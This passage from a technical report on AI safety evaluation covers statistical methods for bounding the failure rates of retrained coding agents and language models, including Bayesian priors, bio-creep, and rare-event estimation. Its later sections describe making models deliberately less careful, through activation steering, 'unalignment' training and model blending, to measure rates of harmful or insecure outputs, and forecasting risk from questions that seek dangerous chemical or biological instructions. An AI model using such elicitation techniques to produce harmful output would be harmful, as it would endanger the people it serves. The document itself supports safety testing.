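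Zhang and colleagues recommend a non-inferiority test, which approves an update only if the evidence rules out a decline larger than a stated margin. They simulated an update that affected 32 groups of tasks and slightly exceeded the permitted decline in one of them. A rule that approved updates unless a test detected harm let this one through 99.7% of the time, while a non-inferiority test let it through 2.6% of the time. Non-inferiority tests can also block good updates. In an experiment on recognising handwritten digits, the test rejected every update, including one that had improved average accuracy, because there was too little test data.

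Running both versions on the same tasks can make a comparison more precise. If *X* and *Y* are the two versions' results on a task, scored 1 for failure and 0 for success, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y)=\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Y)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$$

The covariance is large when the two versions tend to fail on the same tasks. Suppose the old version always fails on 1 in 1,000 tasks, and the new one always fails on half of those and no others. A paired test needs about 16,000 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, about a third as many as an unpaired test needs. The evidence comes from the roughly eight tasks on which only the old version fails.

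Testing both versions on the same tasks hardly helps if failures are equally likely on every task. With failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, both versions would then fail on the same task only once in 2 million tasks. It also does not help if retraining fixes all the old failures but creates different ones. The developer has to run both versions to find out how much their failures overlap, so it would be unwise to plan on needing fewer tasks.

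Sun and colleagues also use paired runs to limit a new version's error rate. They start with a known limit for a reference method, add an upper bound on the new version's additional errors, and subtract a lower bound on the errors it avoids. This can save many simulations when the permitted error rate is around 5%, but it would not help the coding agent much. Even if the old version's failure rate were known to be below 1 in 2,000, showing that retraining adds less than another 1 in 2,000 would take 5,990 trials without a new failure. Testing the new version directly would establish the same combined limit, 1 in 1,000, with only 2,995 failure-free trials.

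*BRIDGE* (2026), a method for deciding whether to accept model updates, tests only whether the new version is better than the current one. That is a reasonable way to choose between two versions, but the better one may still miss the target failure rate. If the paired tasks are a fresh random sample, the same runs can also be used to calculate an upper bound on the new version's failure rate.

### Slow decline over many updates

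An agent can get steadily worse even if each update is almost as good as the last. Suppose the developer accepts any version whose failure rate is no more than 10% higher than the previous version's. An agent that starts at 1 in 2,000 could reach 1 in 933 after eight updates, and 1 in 14 after 52. Testing each version against the previous one would be unlikely to reveal this, because detecting a single 10% increase from 1 in 2,000 takes about 3.3 million trials of each version.

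Approved drugs can get gradually worse over a series of trials if each trial compares a new drug with the most recently approved one and allows it to be slightly worse. Medical researchers call this bio-creep. Feng and colleagues argue that the risk is greater for medical software, since companies can change software more quickly and easily than drugs.

In one simulation, a company repeatedly proposed updates to a diagnostic program. The program's accuracy was measured by its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update was acceptable if it improved at least one measure and lowered neither by more than 5 percentage points. Each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the company alternated which measure it lowered. Every update was acceptable on its own, but each consecutive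 pair lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

| Version used for comparison | Average number of updates approved | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no updates allowed) | 0 | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| The latest approved version | 8.9 | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| The first version | 1.2 | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| Every earlier approved version, with a limit on total risk | 1.0 | 77.8% | 78.1% |

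The program lost about 7 percentage points on both measures over 200 steps when each update was compared only with the latest approved version. Comparing each update with every earlier approved version almost entirely prevented this decline.

Comparing every update with only the first version worked almost as well here, but not in a second simulation, in which the program improved at first and then alternately got worse and better. The first version scored about 70% on both measures. The final program scored 75% when updates were compared only with that version, because an update could lose most of the earlier improvement and still be approved. It scored about 80% when updates were compared with every earlier approved version, or just with the latest.

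Testing each new version of the coding agent against the fixed target of 1 in 1,000 limits how far it can decline, but an agent that fails in 1 of 10,000 tasks could still gradually come to fail almost ten times as often. To preserve earlier improvements, a developer could lower the target after demonstrating a better rate, or periodically compare the current version with the best earlier one. Feng and colleagues similarly suggest that experts could review the system thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic rules for approving updates in between.

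These safeguards are less reliable when conditions change. In another simulation, the better of two versions could later become the worse one. The strict rule approved updates that looked good only temporarily, and both measures ended at about 63%, compared with 77% for a program that never changed. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that earlier guarantees against bio-creep require data from the same distribution throughout. The developer of a coding agent should therefore keep its best earlier versions working and run them on current tasks alongside each new version, because their old scores may reflect work that users no longer give the agent.

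## Using results from the previous version

A developer who has tested the old version thoroughly will want those trials to count towards the new version. The simplest method is to add the two sets of trials together. Suppose the old coding agent completed 2,500 trials without a failure and the retrained agent completes 495. The total is 2,995, the number needed to claim fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 at 95% confidence. But the formula for that number uses a single failure rate, so pooling the trials assumes that both versions have the same rate. If retraining has raised the rate to 1 in 500, the new agent still has a 37% chance of completing its 495 trials without a failure, and the old trials do not reduce that chance.

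IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic control systems, accepts past operation as evidence only if it comes from an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, think it reasonable to object that this is too strict. They argue that small changes can radically reduce reliability but rarely do, so experience with the old system remains relevant. Deciding how much to discount that experience is the hard part.

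### Prior beliefs and clean trials

Bayesian updating offers a way to give old evidence partial weight. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution *F* over the possible failure rates, and adjusts it in the light of the trials. Rates that made the results likely gain probability and the others lose it. After *n* trials without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the rate *p* is at most the target *p₀* is

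$$P(p\le p_0\mid n\text{ clean trials})=\frac{\int_0^{p_0}(1-p)^n\,dF(p)}{\int_0^{1}(1-p)^n\,dF(p)}$$

Bayesian inference requires a prior, which assigns probabilities to all possible failure rates. Nobody can fully justify these probabilities, so assessors often choose a standard prior for convenience. A uniform prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With this prior, 95% confidence in a rate below 1 in 1,000 requires 2,994 trials without a failure, one fewer than the zero-failure test. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, requires only about 1,920 because it puts more probability on very low rates.

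The choice of curve can matter far more than that. Suppose the assessor can justify only one belief, an 85% probability that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000. One smooth prior that fits this belief assigns probability *x*^0.0176 to rates of *x* or lower. With this prior, 32 clean trials give 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. So few trials are enough because the prior spreads the remaining 15% over all higher rates, including 4% on rates above 1 in 10, which a few dozen clean trials almost rule out. The assessor had no evidence for that spread. Zhao, Banks and colleagues warn in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that even uniform and Jeffreys priors can be dangerously optimistic when tests produce few or no failures.

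### The least favourable prior

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as a probability *θ* that the failure rate is at most some low value *ε*, instead of choosing a full curve for the prior. The assessor then uses the prior that gives the least confidence in the claim among all those that fit the statement.

When no trial fails, this prior is easy to find. The probability *θ* belongs somewhere between 0 and *ε*. Clean trials are least likely at the top of that range, so placing all of *θ* exactly at *ε* gains the least from them. The remaining 1 − *θ* belongs above *ε*. Any of it placed between *ε* and *p₀* would support the claim, so the least favourable prior puts it all above *p₀*. It also puts it as close to *p₀* as possible, since an agent that only just misses the target is the bad agent most likely to produce a clean record.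 Only two possible rates remain, and the confidence becomes

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p_0)^n}$$

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) prove in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that no prior consistent with the assessor's belief gives a lower figure. The table shows how many failure-free trials the coding agent needs for 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

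| Prior confidence θ | If the belief is "at most 1 in 10,000" | If the belief is "at most 1 in 2,000" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 | 10,276 |
| 50% | 3,270 | 5,885 |
| 70% | 2,329 | 4,192 |
| 85% | 1,344 | 2,418 |
| 90% | 830 | 1,494 |

If the assessor's prior belief is weak, the method requires more than the zero-failure test's 2,995 trials. With *ε* at 1 in 10,000, it saves trials only if the assessor starts with at least 56% confidence. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock's method requires 275 million miles without a death to show that the cars are as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who starts 10% confident needs 476 million.

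If *ε* equals *p₀*, clean trials do not raise the assessor's confidence in the worst case. An assessor who is 85% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, and can say nothing more, will still be 85% confident after a million clean trials. The least favourable prior puts 85% on a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 and 15% on a rate just above it, and no test can distinguish between them. To benefit from testing, the assessor needs some justified belief that the agent is better than the target.

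A single failed trial can also greatly reduce the confidence this method gives. If the good possibility is an agent that almost never fails, one failure is strong evidence for the bad possibility, so the assessor has to state the lowest possible failure rate. If that limit is one in a million and the assessor starts with 85% confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000, the coding agent needs about 8,120 trials with one failure, compared with 4,742 for the exact binomial bound. With no lower limit, one failure reduces the worst-case confidence to zero.

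The most cautious prior depends on what the assessor is calculating. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates the worst-case probability that software will handle its next *m* tasks without a failure. For the coding agent, after 1,344 clean trials and with the same 85% belief, that probability is about 87.5% for the next 1,000 tasks. The prior that produces this worst case puts the remaining 15% on a failure rate of about 1 in 1,450, which meets the target. An assessor who used the prior from the other calculation would get a slightly optimistic answer.

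### Carrying confidence to the new version

Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that the old agent's failure rate was below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that the new agent is no worse. The chance that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is at most 5% + 10% = 15%, whether or not the two beliefs are independent. If both are right, the new agent's rate is also below 1 in 10,000, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident of that before testing. After 1,344 trials of the new agent without a failure, the assessor can be 95% confident that its rate is below 1 in 1,000. The zero-failure test requires more than twice as many trials.

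The 95% confidence in the old agent must also be a degree of belief. Passing a test of 29,956 trials without a failure would not establish this, because the 95% in that test is the minimum chance that an agent with a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 would fail it. The assessor could instead use conservative Bayesian inference. If they start out 70% confident that the old agent's failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, about 23,300 trials without a failure would make them 95% confident that it is at most 1 in 10,000.

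An agent that fails exactly 1 time in 1,000 has a 26% chance of getting through 1,344 trials without a failure, compared with 5% for 2,995. The shorter test is easier for a bad agent to pass, so its result depends partly on what the assessor believed beforehand. If the assessor was justified in being 90% confident that the new agent is no worse than the old one, 1,344 clean trials support 95% confidence in the target. If only 70% was justified, they support 86%, and if only 50% was justified, they support 73%. A developer who publishes the 95% figure should therefore also publish the beliefs behind it. The calculation also assumes that trials are independent, and Salako and Zhao showed that even a small doubt about this can limit the confidence that clean trials justify.

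### When a good record counts against the new version

After seeing the old agent's results, the assessor must still be 90% confident that the new agent is no worse. The better the old agent turns out to be, the harder it is for the new one to match it.

Zhao and colleagues work out the worst case when the assessor forms both beliefs before any testing. Let *θ* be the confidence that the old version's rate is at most *ε*, and *φ* the confidence that the new version is no worse. After *N* clean trials of the old version and *n* of the new one, and with no lower limit on the failure rate, the worst-case confidence in the new version is

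$$\frac{(\theta+\varphi-1)(1-\varepsilon)^{N+n}}{(\theta+\varphi-1)(1-\varepsilon)^{N+n}+(1-\theta)(1-p_0)^{N+n}+(1-\varphi)(1-p_0)^{n}}$$

The last term in the denominator represents an old version that never fails and a new one that just misses the target. Clean trials of the old version make every possibility less likely except this one. If both beliefs start at 90% and *ε* is 1 in 10,000, showing with 95% confidence that the coding agent's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes the following numbers of trials.

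| Clean trials of the old version | Clean trials needed for the new version |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,731 |
| 3,000 | 1,348 |
| 10,000 | 2,072 |
| 30,000 | 4,293 |
| 100,000 | 12,067 |

A few thousand old trials help, but with 30,000 the developer would do better to start again with a zero-failure test. Zhao and colleagues' results for self-driving cars show how sensitive the calculation is to *φ*, the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. After the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, the new version needs no further miles if the assessor is certain, about 19 million if the assessor is 99% sure, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80% sure. Adding old and new miles together is therefore justified only if the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, though the two rates need not be equal.

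Few people would believe that an excellent old agent implies an inadequate new one. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to this worst case, and suggest that an assessor who gets an absurd result should look for relevant evidence they have not yet stated. But they warn that an unwelcome conclusion is not in itself a reason to reject a prior, and that picking whichever assumption gives the most favourable answer would be unethical and dangerous.

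Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, found an assumption that removes the problem. They call it unconditional improvement: the assessor has confidence *φ* that the new version is no worse, whatever the old version's true rate. More clean trials of the old version then never reduce confidence in the new one. As their number grows, the worst-case confidence approaches

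$$\frac{\varphi(1-\varepsilon)^{n}}{\varphi(1-\varepsilon)^{n}+(1-\varphi)(1-p_0)^{n}}$$

This is the formula for a single version with *φ* in place of *θ*. If *φ* is 90%, the new coding agent would need 830 clean trials. If *φ* is 95% or more, it would need none, which Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge is possible in theory. The claim about the new version would then depend entirely on somebody's judgement of the change.

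### Expected failure rates after a replacement

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) studies a related question, the probability that a new system will fail on its next use. One of its examples is an emergency shutdown system that replaces an older one in a nuclear plant. Suppose the assessor is 99% confident that the old system fails at most 1 time in 1,000 and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case probability of failure is 11%, because the assessor has not ruled out a new system that fails every time. Ten tests without a failure reduce it to about 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to 0.104%. More tests cannot bring it below 0.1%, the lowest bound the assessor was willing to claim for the old system's failure rate.

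The floor disappears if the old system might be completely free of faults. If the probability of that is 50% and the other beliefs are unchanged, 10,000 tests without a failure reduce the worst-case figure to about 1 in 27,000. That assumption may be reasonable for simple shutdown software, but hardly for a coding agent built on a language model.

Littlewood and colleagues also point out that an assessor who is certain the new system is no worse than the old one can still be too optimistic if they use the old system's distribution of possible failure rates as the prior for the new one. In one of their examples, the old system's expected rate is about 1 in 1,000. After 100,000 tests without a failure, this prior would put the new system's expected rate at about 9 in a million, but the worst case consistent with the assessor's belief is 26 in a million, almost three times as high. This is because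 the new system could be mediocre in the cases where the old one would have been terrible, and it takes many more failure-free tests to rule out a mediocre system than a terrible one.

### What could justify 90% for a retrained model

Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had quantified the belief that a new system is no worse than the old one, although such arguments are common. For ordinary bug fixes, they suggest that 50% would be a cautious figure, since programmers improve a program more often than they damage it. For the coding agent, 50% is too low to be useful, because only 45% confidence would carry over from the old version and the new one would need 3,493 clean trials, more than a zero-failure test requires.

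Salako and colleagues recommend basing the figure on how often similar changes have reduced reliability in the past. If a developer had made 29 comparable updates and none had raised the rate of unauthorised deletions, the zero-failure formula would support a figure of 90%, at 95% confidence. But finding out whether a single update raised such a low rate can take tens of thousands of trials of each version, so few developers will have a record like that. The past updates also have to resemble the new one. Many updates to coding agents are meant to make them more capable, and Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues point out that a change meant to improve performance need not improve safety.

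The argument that a new version has improved is strongest when the developer has added a safeguard. Suppose the developer leaves the weights alone and adds a filter that blocks any command to delete files outside the project folder. The old agent would have failed on nearly every task that the filtered agent fails on, so the new failure rate should be no higher, whatever the old rate was. This is not certain, because an agent might respond to a blocked command by trying something more destructive. Retraining at the same time would undermine the argument, because training can cause failures in tasks the old agent handled safely. A developer who wants to use old trials as evidence about the new version could therefore release the filter and the retrained weights as separate updates.

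A safeguard that stays the same in both versions can also help. Self-driving cars often have relatively simple safety systems that can stop the car and that engineers can check by conventional methods. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such systems might keep a car's overall accident rate low and roughly constant while the machine-learning software changes. They offer this only as a first approximation, because new software also changes the kinds of mistake that the safety system has to catch. A sandbox could serve the same purpose for a coding agent. Confidence in the new version would then come mainly from the sandbox, so it would apply only to users who keep the sandbox switched on.

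Methods for using evidence from the training process are less developed. Zhao, Banks and colleagues propose basing prior confidence on how engineers built, trained and verified a neural network, for example on mathematical limits on its errors with new data. They describe this as an initial idea and apply it to classifiers that stay fixed in use. Considerable further work would be needed to support a 90% belief about how often a retrained agent deletes files.

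Regression tests and reruns of past failures probably offer the most practical support for the claim that the new version is no worse. They can make a serious decline less plausible, though converting their results into a percentage still requires judgement. The developer must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If failure-free results from the fresh random sample helped persuade the assessor that the new version is no worse, those trials cannot also count among the 1,344.

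### Trends across versions

A developer could use failure data from the whole series of versions instead of comparing only two. Reliability growth models assume that each failure reveals a fault, which engineers then try to fix, so failures should become less frequent. The models fit a curve to the intervals between past failures and extend it to predict the next interval.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied eight such models to 51 months of Waymo's tests in California. The data contained 528 disengagements, events in which a human driver took over from the software. The models' predictions differed, and most were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Correcting each model for the usual error in its earlier predictions brought the predictions closer together. The best estimate was a median of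 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement.

Pan and colleagues reanalysed disengagements at four companies from December 2017 to November 2019. For each company *m* and month *t*, their model treats the number of disengagements as a random count with an expected value of

$$x_{mt}\,e^{\alpha_m+\beta_m t}$$

where *x* is the number of miles driven and *β* measures the trend. The table converts their estimates into monthly percentage changes, with approximate 95% ranges.

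| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Cruise and Pony AI clearly improved. Waymo had the lowest rate but no clear trend. Its monthly counts varied about twice as much as a simple random process would produce, and ignoring this would have made its small decline look more certain than it was. Pan and colleagues caution that changes in a company's fleet or routes could also have affected the results.

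This is evidence of progress over many software updates, but it does not show that any particular update was safe. The model has a term for the month but none for the software release, so an update that made the cars worse could go unnoticed in the average. Pan and colleagues recommend recording the software version alongside each failure and its mileage, which would let analysts compare failure rates before and after an update.

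Zhao, Salako and colleagues object to using disengagement trends for safety claims at all, because nervous drivers take over when they don't need to and inattentive ones miss real danger. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more and intervene less, so the disengagement rate could fall even if the remaining mistakes are more dangerous. Judging companies by disengagements would also encourage them to reduce disengagements instead of accidents. Similarly, how often users interrupt a coding agent would be a poor measure of how many files it deletes.

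Their other objection would apply even to perfect accident data. An update can raise the failure rate even if the overall trend is downward, and the claim that matters is about the latest update. Suppose a coding agent's failure rate has fallen steadily and the trend predicts 1 in 10,000 for the next version, but retraining has raised it to 1 in 500. The prediction would stay at 1 in 10,000 until failures began to appear, after about 500 tasks on average. If the developer had relied on the trend instead of testing, users would experience those failures.

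Zhao, Salako and colleagues do think trends can supply the prior belief in conservative Bayesian inference. The developer would start from the trend's prediction and then run fresh trials on the new version. For this to work, the growth model would need a good record at the confidence level the assessor wants to use, meaning that its 95% predictions had been right about 95% of the time. Researchers have rarely checked growth models at such high confidence levels. A coding agent's developer would also need many versions with well-measured failure rates, and measuring those rates well would already require large tests on every release.

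## Estimating rates too low to count

Counting failures to show that a coding agent fails less than once in a million tasks would cost about $3 million for every new version, at the invented price used earlier. Researchers have developed cheaper methods. Some make failures more common by a known amount and then correct for it. Others measure failures where they are common and extend the trend to where they are rare.

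The right method depends on why the failures are rare. The invented agent from earlier deletes files once in 100,000 ordinary edits, so a tester could repeat one edit thousands of times without seeing a failure. It fails one time in five on scripts that redefine the home directory, but those scripts make up only 0.1% of tasks. Making bad outputs more common helps to measure the failure rate on ordinary edits, but it won't reveal a dangerous kind of script that the tester hasn't thought of. Testers can look for such scripts directly, though that search won't measure the tiny failure probability shared by every ordinary edit.

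Rare outputs matter even when a model looks safe. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most probable next piece of text. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests.

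### Sampling from a less careful model

Importance sampling applies the reweighting used earlier for test scenarios to the outputs for a single scenario. The tester runs a related model that fails more often, then corrects for the difference. Let *p(y)* be the probability that the agent under test produces output *y* in the scenario, and *q(y)* the probability that the less careful model produces it. Let *h(y)* be 1 if *y* is a failure and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by *q(y)* leaves the agent's failure probability unchanged:

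$$\theta(s)=\sum_y p(y)\,h(y)=\sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,h(y)$$

The last sum is an average over the less careful model's outputs, so the tester can estimate it from *k* runs of that model:

$$\hat\theta(s)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

The weight of an output *y* is the ratio *p(y)*/*q(y)*. A language model generates text in short pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each, so the tester can calculate *p(y)* and *q(y)* by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in *y*.

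Suppose the agent wipes the home directory in 1 of 100,000 runs of a scenario, always with the same command, and the less careful model does so in 1 of 10. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001. In 1,000 runs, the less careful model fails about 100 times, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. Its standard error is about 10% of the rate. Counting the agent's own failures would take about 11 million runs to reach the same precision.

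The saving disappears if the less careful model rarely produces one of the agent's kinds of failure. Suppose the agent also deletes too much through a badly written wildcard (a pattern that matches many file names) in 9 of 100,000 runs, which brings its true failure probability to 1 in 10,000. The less careful model often wipes the home directory but makes the wildcard mistake in only 1 of 100,000 runs. In 99% of tests with 1,000 runs, the tester never sees that mistake and gets an estimate of about 1 in 100,000, ten times too low. In the other 1%, a single wildcard failure with a weight of 9 makes the estimate about 90 times too high. The method is therefore correct on average, but its estimate is nearly always far too low. The usual standard error doesn't reveal the problem, because all the failures the tester sees have the same small weight.

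False alarms from the judge also inflate the estimate. A harmless output has a weight of about 1, so wrongly flagging one in 1,000 runs adds about 1 in 1,000 to the estimate.

Angell and colleagues make a model less careful by steering its activations, the model's internal signals. They subtract the average activations on safe examples from those on unsafe examples and add a multiple of the difference during generation. They then bring the steered model closer to the original, either by mixing the two models' probabilities for each token or by letting the original finish an answer that the steered model began. This method matched the estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer runs, and 500 runs were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The direct estimates came from 10,000 runs per request, which would contain only about one failure at that rate, so the comparison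 is weakest for the rarest failures. They also found that innocuous rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one scenario may be a poor guide to similar ones.

Long outputs cause another difficulty, because the weight is a product over every token. If the two models' probabilities differ by 1% at each of 1,000 tokens, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 21,000. A coding agent can write that many tokens in one task.

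Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the less careful model instead of steering it. They adjust a copy of the original's weights to make the rare event more likely, and hold it closer to the original whenever a few outputs begin to dominate the estimate. Training uses a smooth score that rises as an output approaches the event, so it needs no examples of failures. They tested the method on over 300 events with known probabilities. One family of events depends on particular tokens appearing in the output. For events in that family with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as counting, even including the compute used for training. But the models were small. With 128 runs per estimate on the smaller one, 95% of estimates for events below 1 in 10 million were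 within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. A smooth score is also much easier to write for a token than for the unauthorised loss of a file.

Other methods avoid training or steering a second model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) starts many outputs from the original model, pauses them at intervals and copies the ones that seem to be heading for a failure. The copies split the weight of the output they came from. For example, if one of 100 partial outputs looks dangerous, the tester might replace it with 50 copies that each count as 1/5,000 instead of 1/100, and drop some of the harmless ones. The estimate is correct on average however the tester chooses which outputs to copy. The method saves runs only if the model's activations give an early sign of trouble. With a coding agent, the tester would also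 have to copy the file system along with each unfinished task.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a small model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. The method repeatedly cuts a finished output at some point and lets the model rewrite the rest, favouring rewrites with more of the rare property. When Yang and colleagues tried this approach on events with known probabilities below about 1 in 100,000, it never produced one.

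### Extrapolating between two models

A developer who has a safe model and a less safe version of it can also estimate the safe model's failure rate by blending the two. The tester measures the failure rates of several blends that fail often, plots the logarithm of the rate against the blend's proportions, and extends a straight line to the safe model. Reichherzer and colleagues attribute this method to Pernice and Aranguri.

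Reichherzer and colleagues apply the idea to a model *M* and a version *N* that has had further training to make it safer. For each possible next token *u* after the text *h*, the blended model's probability is

$$\log p_\alpha(u\mid h)=\log p_M(u\mid h)+\alpha\,\big[\log p_M(u\mid h)-\log p_N(u\mid h)\big]-\log Z_\alpha(h)$$

The last term makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting *α* to −1 gives the safer model *N*, and setting it to 0 gives *M*. Positive values make whatever the safety training removed stronger than it is in *M*.

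In their first example, Qwen3-8B writes code to compare two secret tokens (security codes). A plain equality test counts as a failure because the time it takes can reveal part of the secret. They measured the failure rate at four values of *α* between 3 and 4.5, using 4,096 runs, about 87 times fewer than measuring both models directly required. The extrapolated line came within a factor of about 2.5 of both direct results. They concede that such an extrapolation would normally be considered reckless and that its success was partly luck.

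A straight line is most likely to mislead when a model has several kinds of failure. Suppose the coding agent wipes the home directory once in a million runs, and each unit of *α* makes this ten times as common. Wildcard mistakes happen 10 times in a million runs at every blend. Three and four units from the agent, the failure rates are about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and almost every failure is a wiped home directory. The line through those points predicts 1 failure in a million runs for the agent, but the true rate is 11 in a million.

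### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Reichherzer and colleagues' own method, Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), needs judged runs at only one blend. It is particularly suited to retraining because the versions before and after a safety fix can serve as *M* and *N*.

The tester must choose how far to raise *α* to amplify failures. Too little amplification produces few failures, while too much makes nearly every run fail, so the curve flattens and its slope no longer reflects what happens at low rates. To choose a value, the tester generates a small batch of outputs at each of about a dozen or more values of *α* and, without anyone having to judge them, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the blend has moved from *M*. The tester then makes about 1,000 new runs at the chosen value, *α\**, and judges each one.

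These runs give both the failure rate at *α\** and the slope of its logarithm. The failure rate *P(α)* is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs. Differentiating that sum and dividing by *P(α)* gives

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log P(\alpha)=\sum_{y\in H}\frac{p_\alpha(y)}{P(\alpha)}\,\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_\alpha(y)$$

where *H* is the set of failing outputs. The fraction is the probability of output *y* given that the run failed, so the slope is an average over failures. For each failure, the tester can calculate from the two models' token probabilities how quickly that exact output becomes more likely as *α* rises. The average of these figures is the estimated slope *ŝ*, and the estimate at any lower value *β* is

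$$\hat P(\beta)=\hat P(\alpha^*)\,e^{(\beta-\alpha^*)\hat s}$$

In the secret-token example, the model failed in 124 of 1,024 runs at an *α* of 4.5, a rate of 12%. The safer model is 5.5 units away. With an invented slope of 1.5, its estimated failure rate would be about 1 in 32,000. A slope 10% steeper would lower that estimate by a factor of 2.3, so over this distance small errors in the slope greatly change the estimate.

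Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 targets, each a particular model on a particular coding task. The typical estimate was close to the count, and 37 of the 41 were within a factor of three. ALE worked for rates down to about 1 in 100,000, where counting can take hundreds of thousands of runs. It used about 1,000 judged runs per target, plus roughly 2,600 unjudged runs for the shorter tasks. In a related comparison of 49 targets, 1,024 direct runs per target would have produced no failures for 30 of them.

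The largest errors came from tasks that required a whole function. The table shows six of the 12 targets of this kind. The third column is the share of the target model's failures that had an identical program among the amplified failures. The last two columns divide each estimate by the direct count, so 1 means they match exactly. Both estimates come from the same amplified runs.

| Security weakness | Direct count | Failures also seen under amplification | ALE | Importance sampling |
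|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable encryption input | 21 in 175,104 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| Unsafe file loading | 5 in 50,000 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| Unsafe file loading, later version | 8 in 100,000 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| Predictable encryption input, earlier version | 20 in 5,120 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| Short encryption key | 18 in 200,192 | 94% | 1.86 | 0.80 |
| Short encryption key, earlier version | 37 in 5,120 | 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

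Importance sampling worked well when the amplified model produced the same failures as the target, but very badly otherwise. ALE handled missing failures better, but one of its estimates was still eight times too low. All eight failures in the direct count for that case came from programs that loaded the file safely but did not catch one type of error, which is not the problem the test was designed to detect. A tester cannot calculate the third column in advance, because it requires the direct count that these methods are meant to replace.

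ALE gives no estimate if more than half of the amplified runs fail. This rule excluded a case in which 698 of 1,024 runs failed and the method would have overestimated two rates, by factors of 11 and 71. Reichherzer and colleagues added the rule after collecting the direct counts for that case, so the rule still needs to be tested on new cases. Their evidence also covers only one model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. Each of the 41 targets had at least five failures in its direct count, so the comparison does not include rates too low to count, which are the ones a developer would most need the method to estimate.

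### Forecasts from the riskiest scenarios

When some scenarios are much more dangerous than others, a small test may miss the worst ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how dangerous the worst scenario in a much larger set would be. They measure each test scenario's probability of failure, even when a single run is unlikely to fail, and study how the highest probabilities grow with the number of scenarios.

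Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests a pattern for that growth. Jones and colleagues convert each failure probability *θ* into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *θ*). Among the most dangerous scenarios, the logarithm of the share with a score above *ψ* should be close to a straight line:

$$\log \Pr(\text{score}>\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores and extend the line. The worst scenario in a larger set of *n* should have roughly the score that one in *n* scenarios exceeds, so its −log *θ* shrinks by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. If that factor is 1.5 and the worst of 1,000 scenarios has a failure probability of 1 in a million, the worst of 10,000 should have a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 460.

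Most of their tests used questions designed to obtain instructions for making dangerous chemical or biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the set sizes they tried, 72% were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. They didn't study what happens when users' questions differ from those in the test, and they gave no margins of error for their forecasts.

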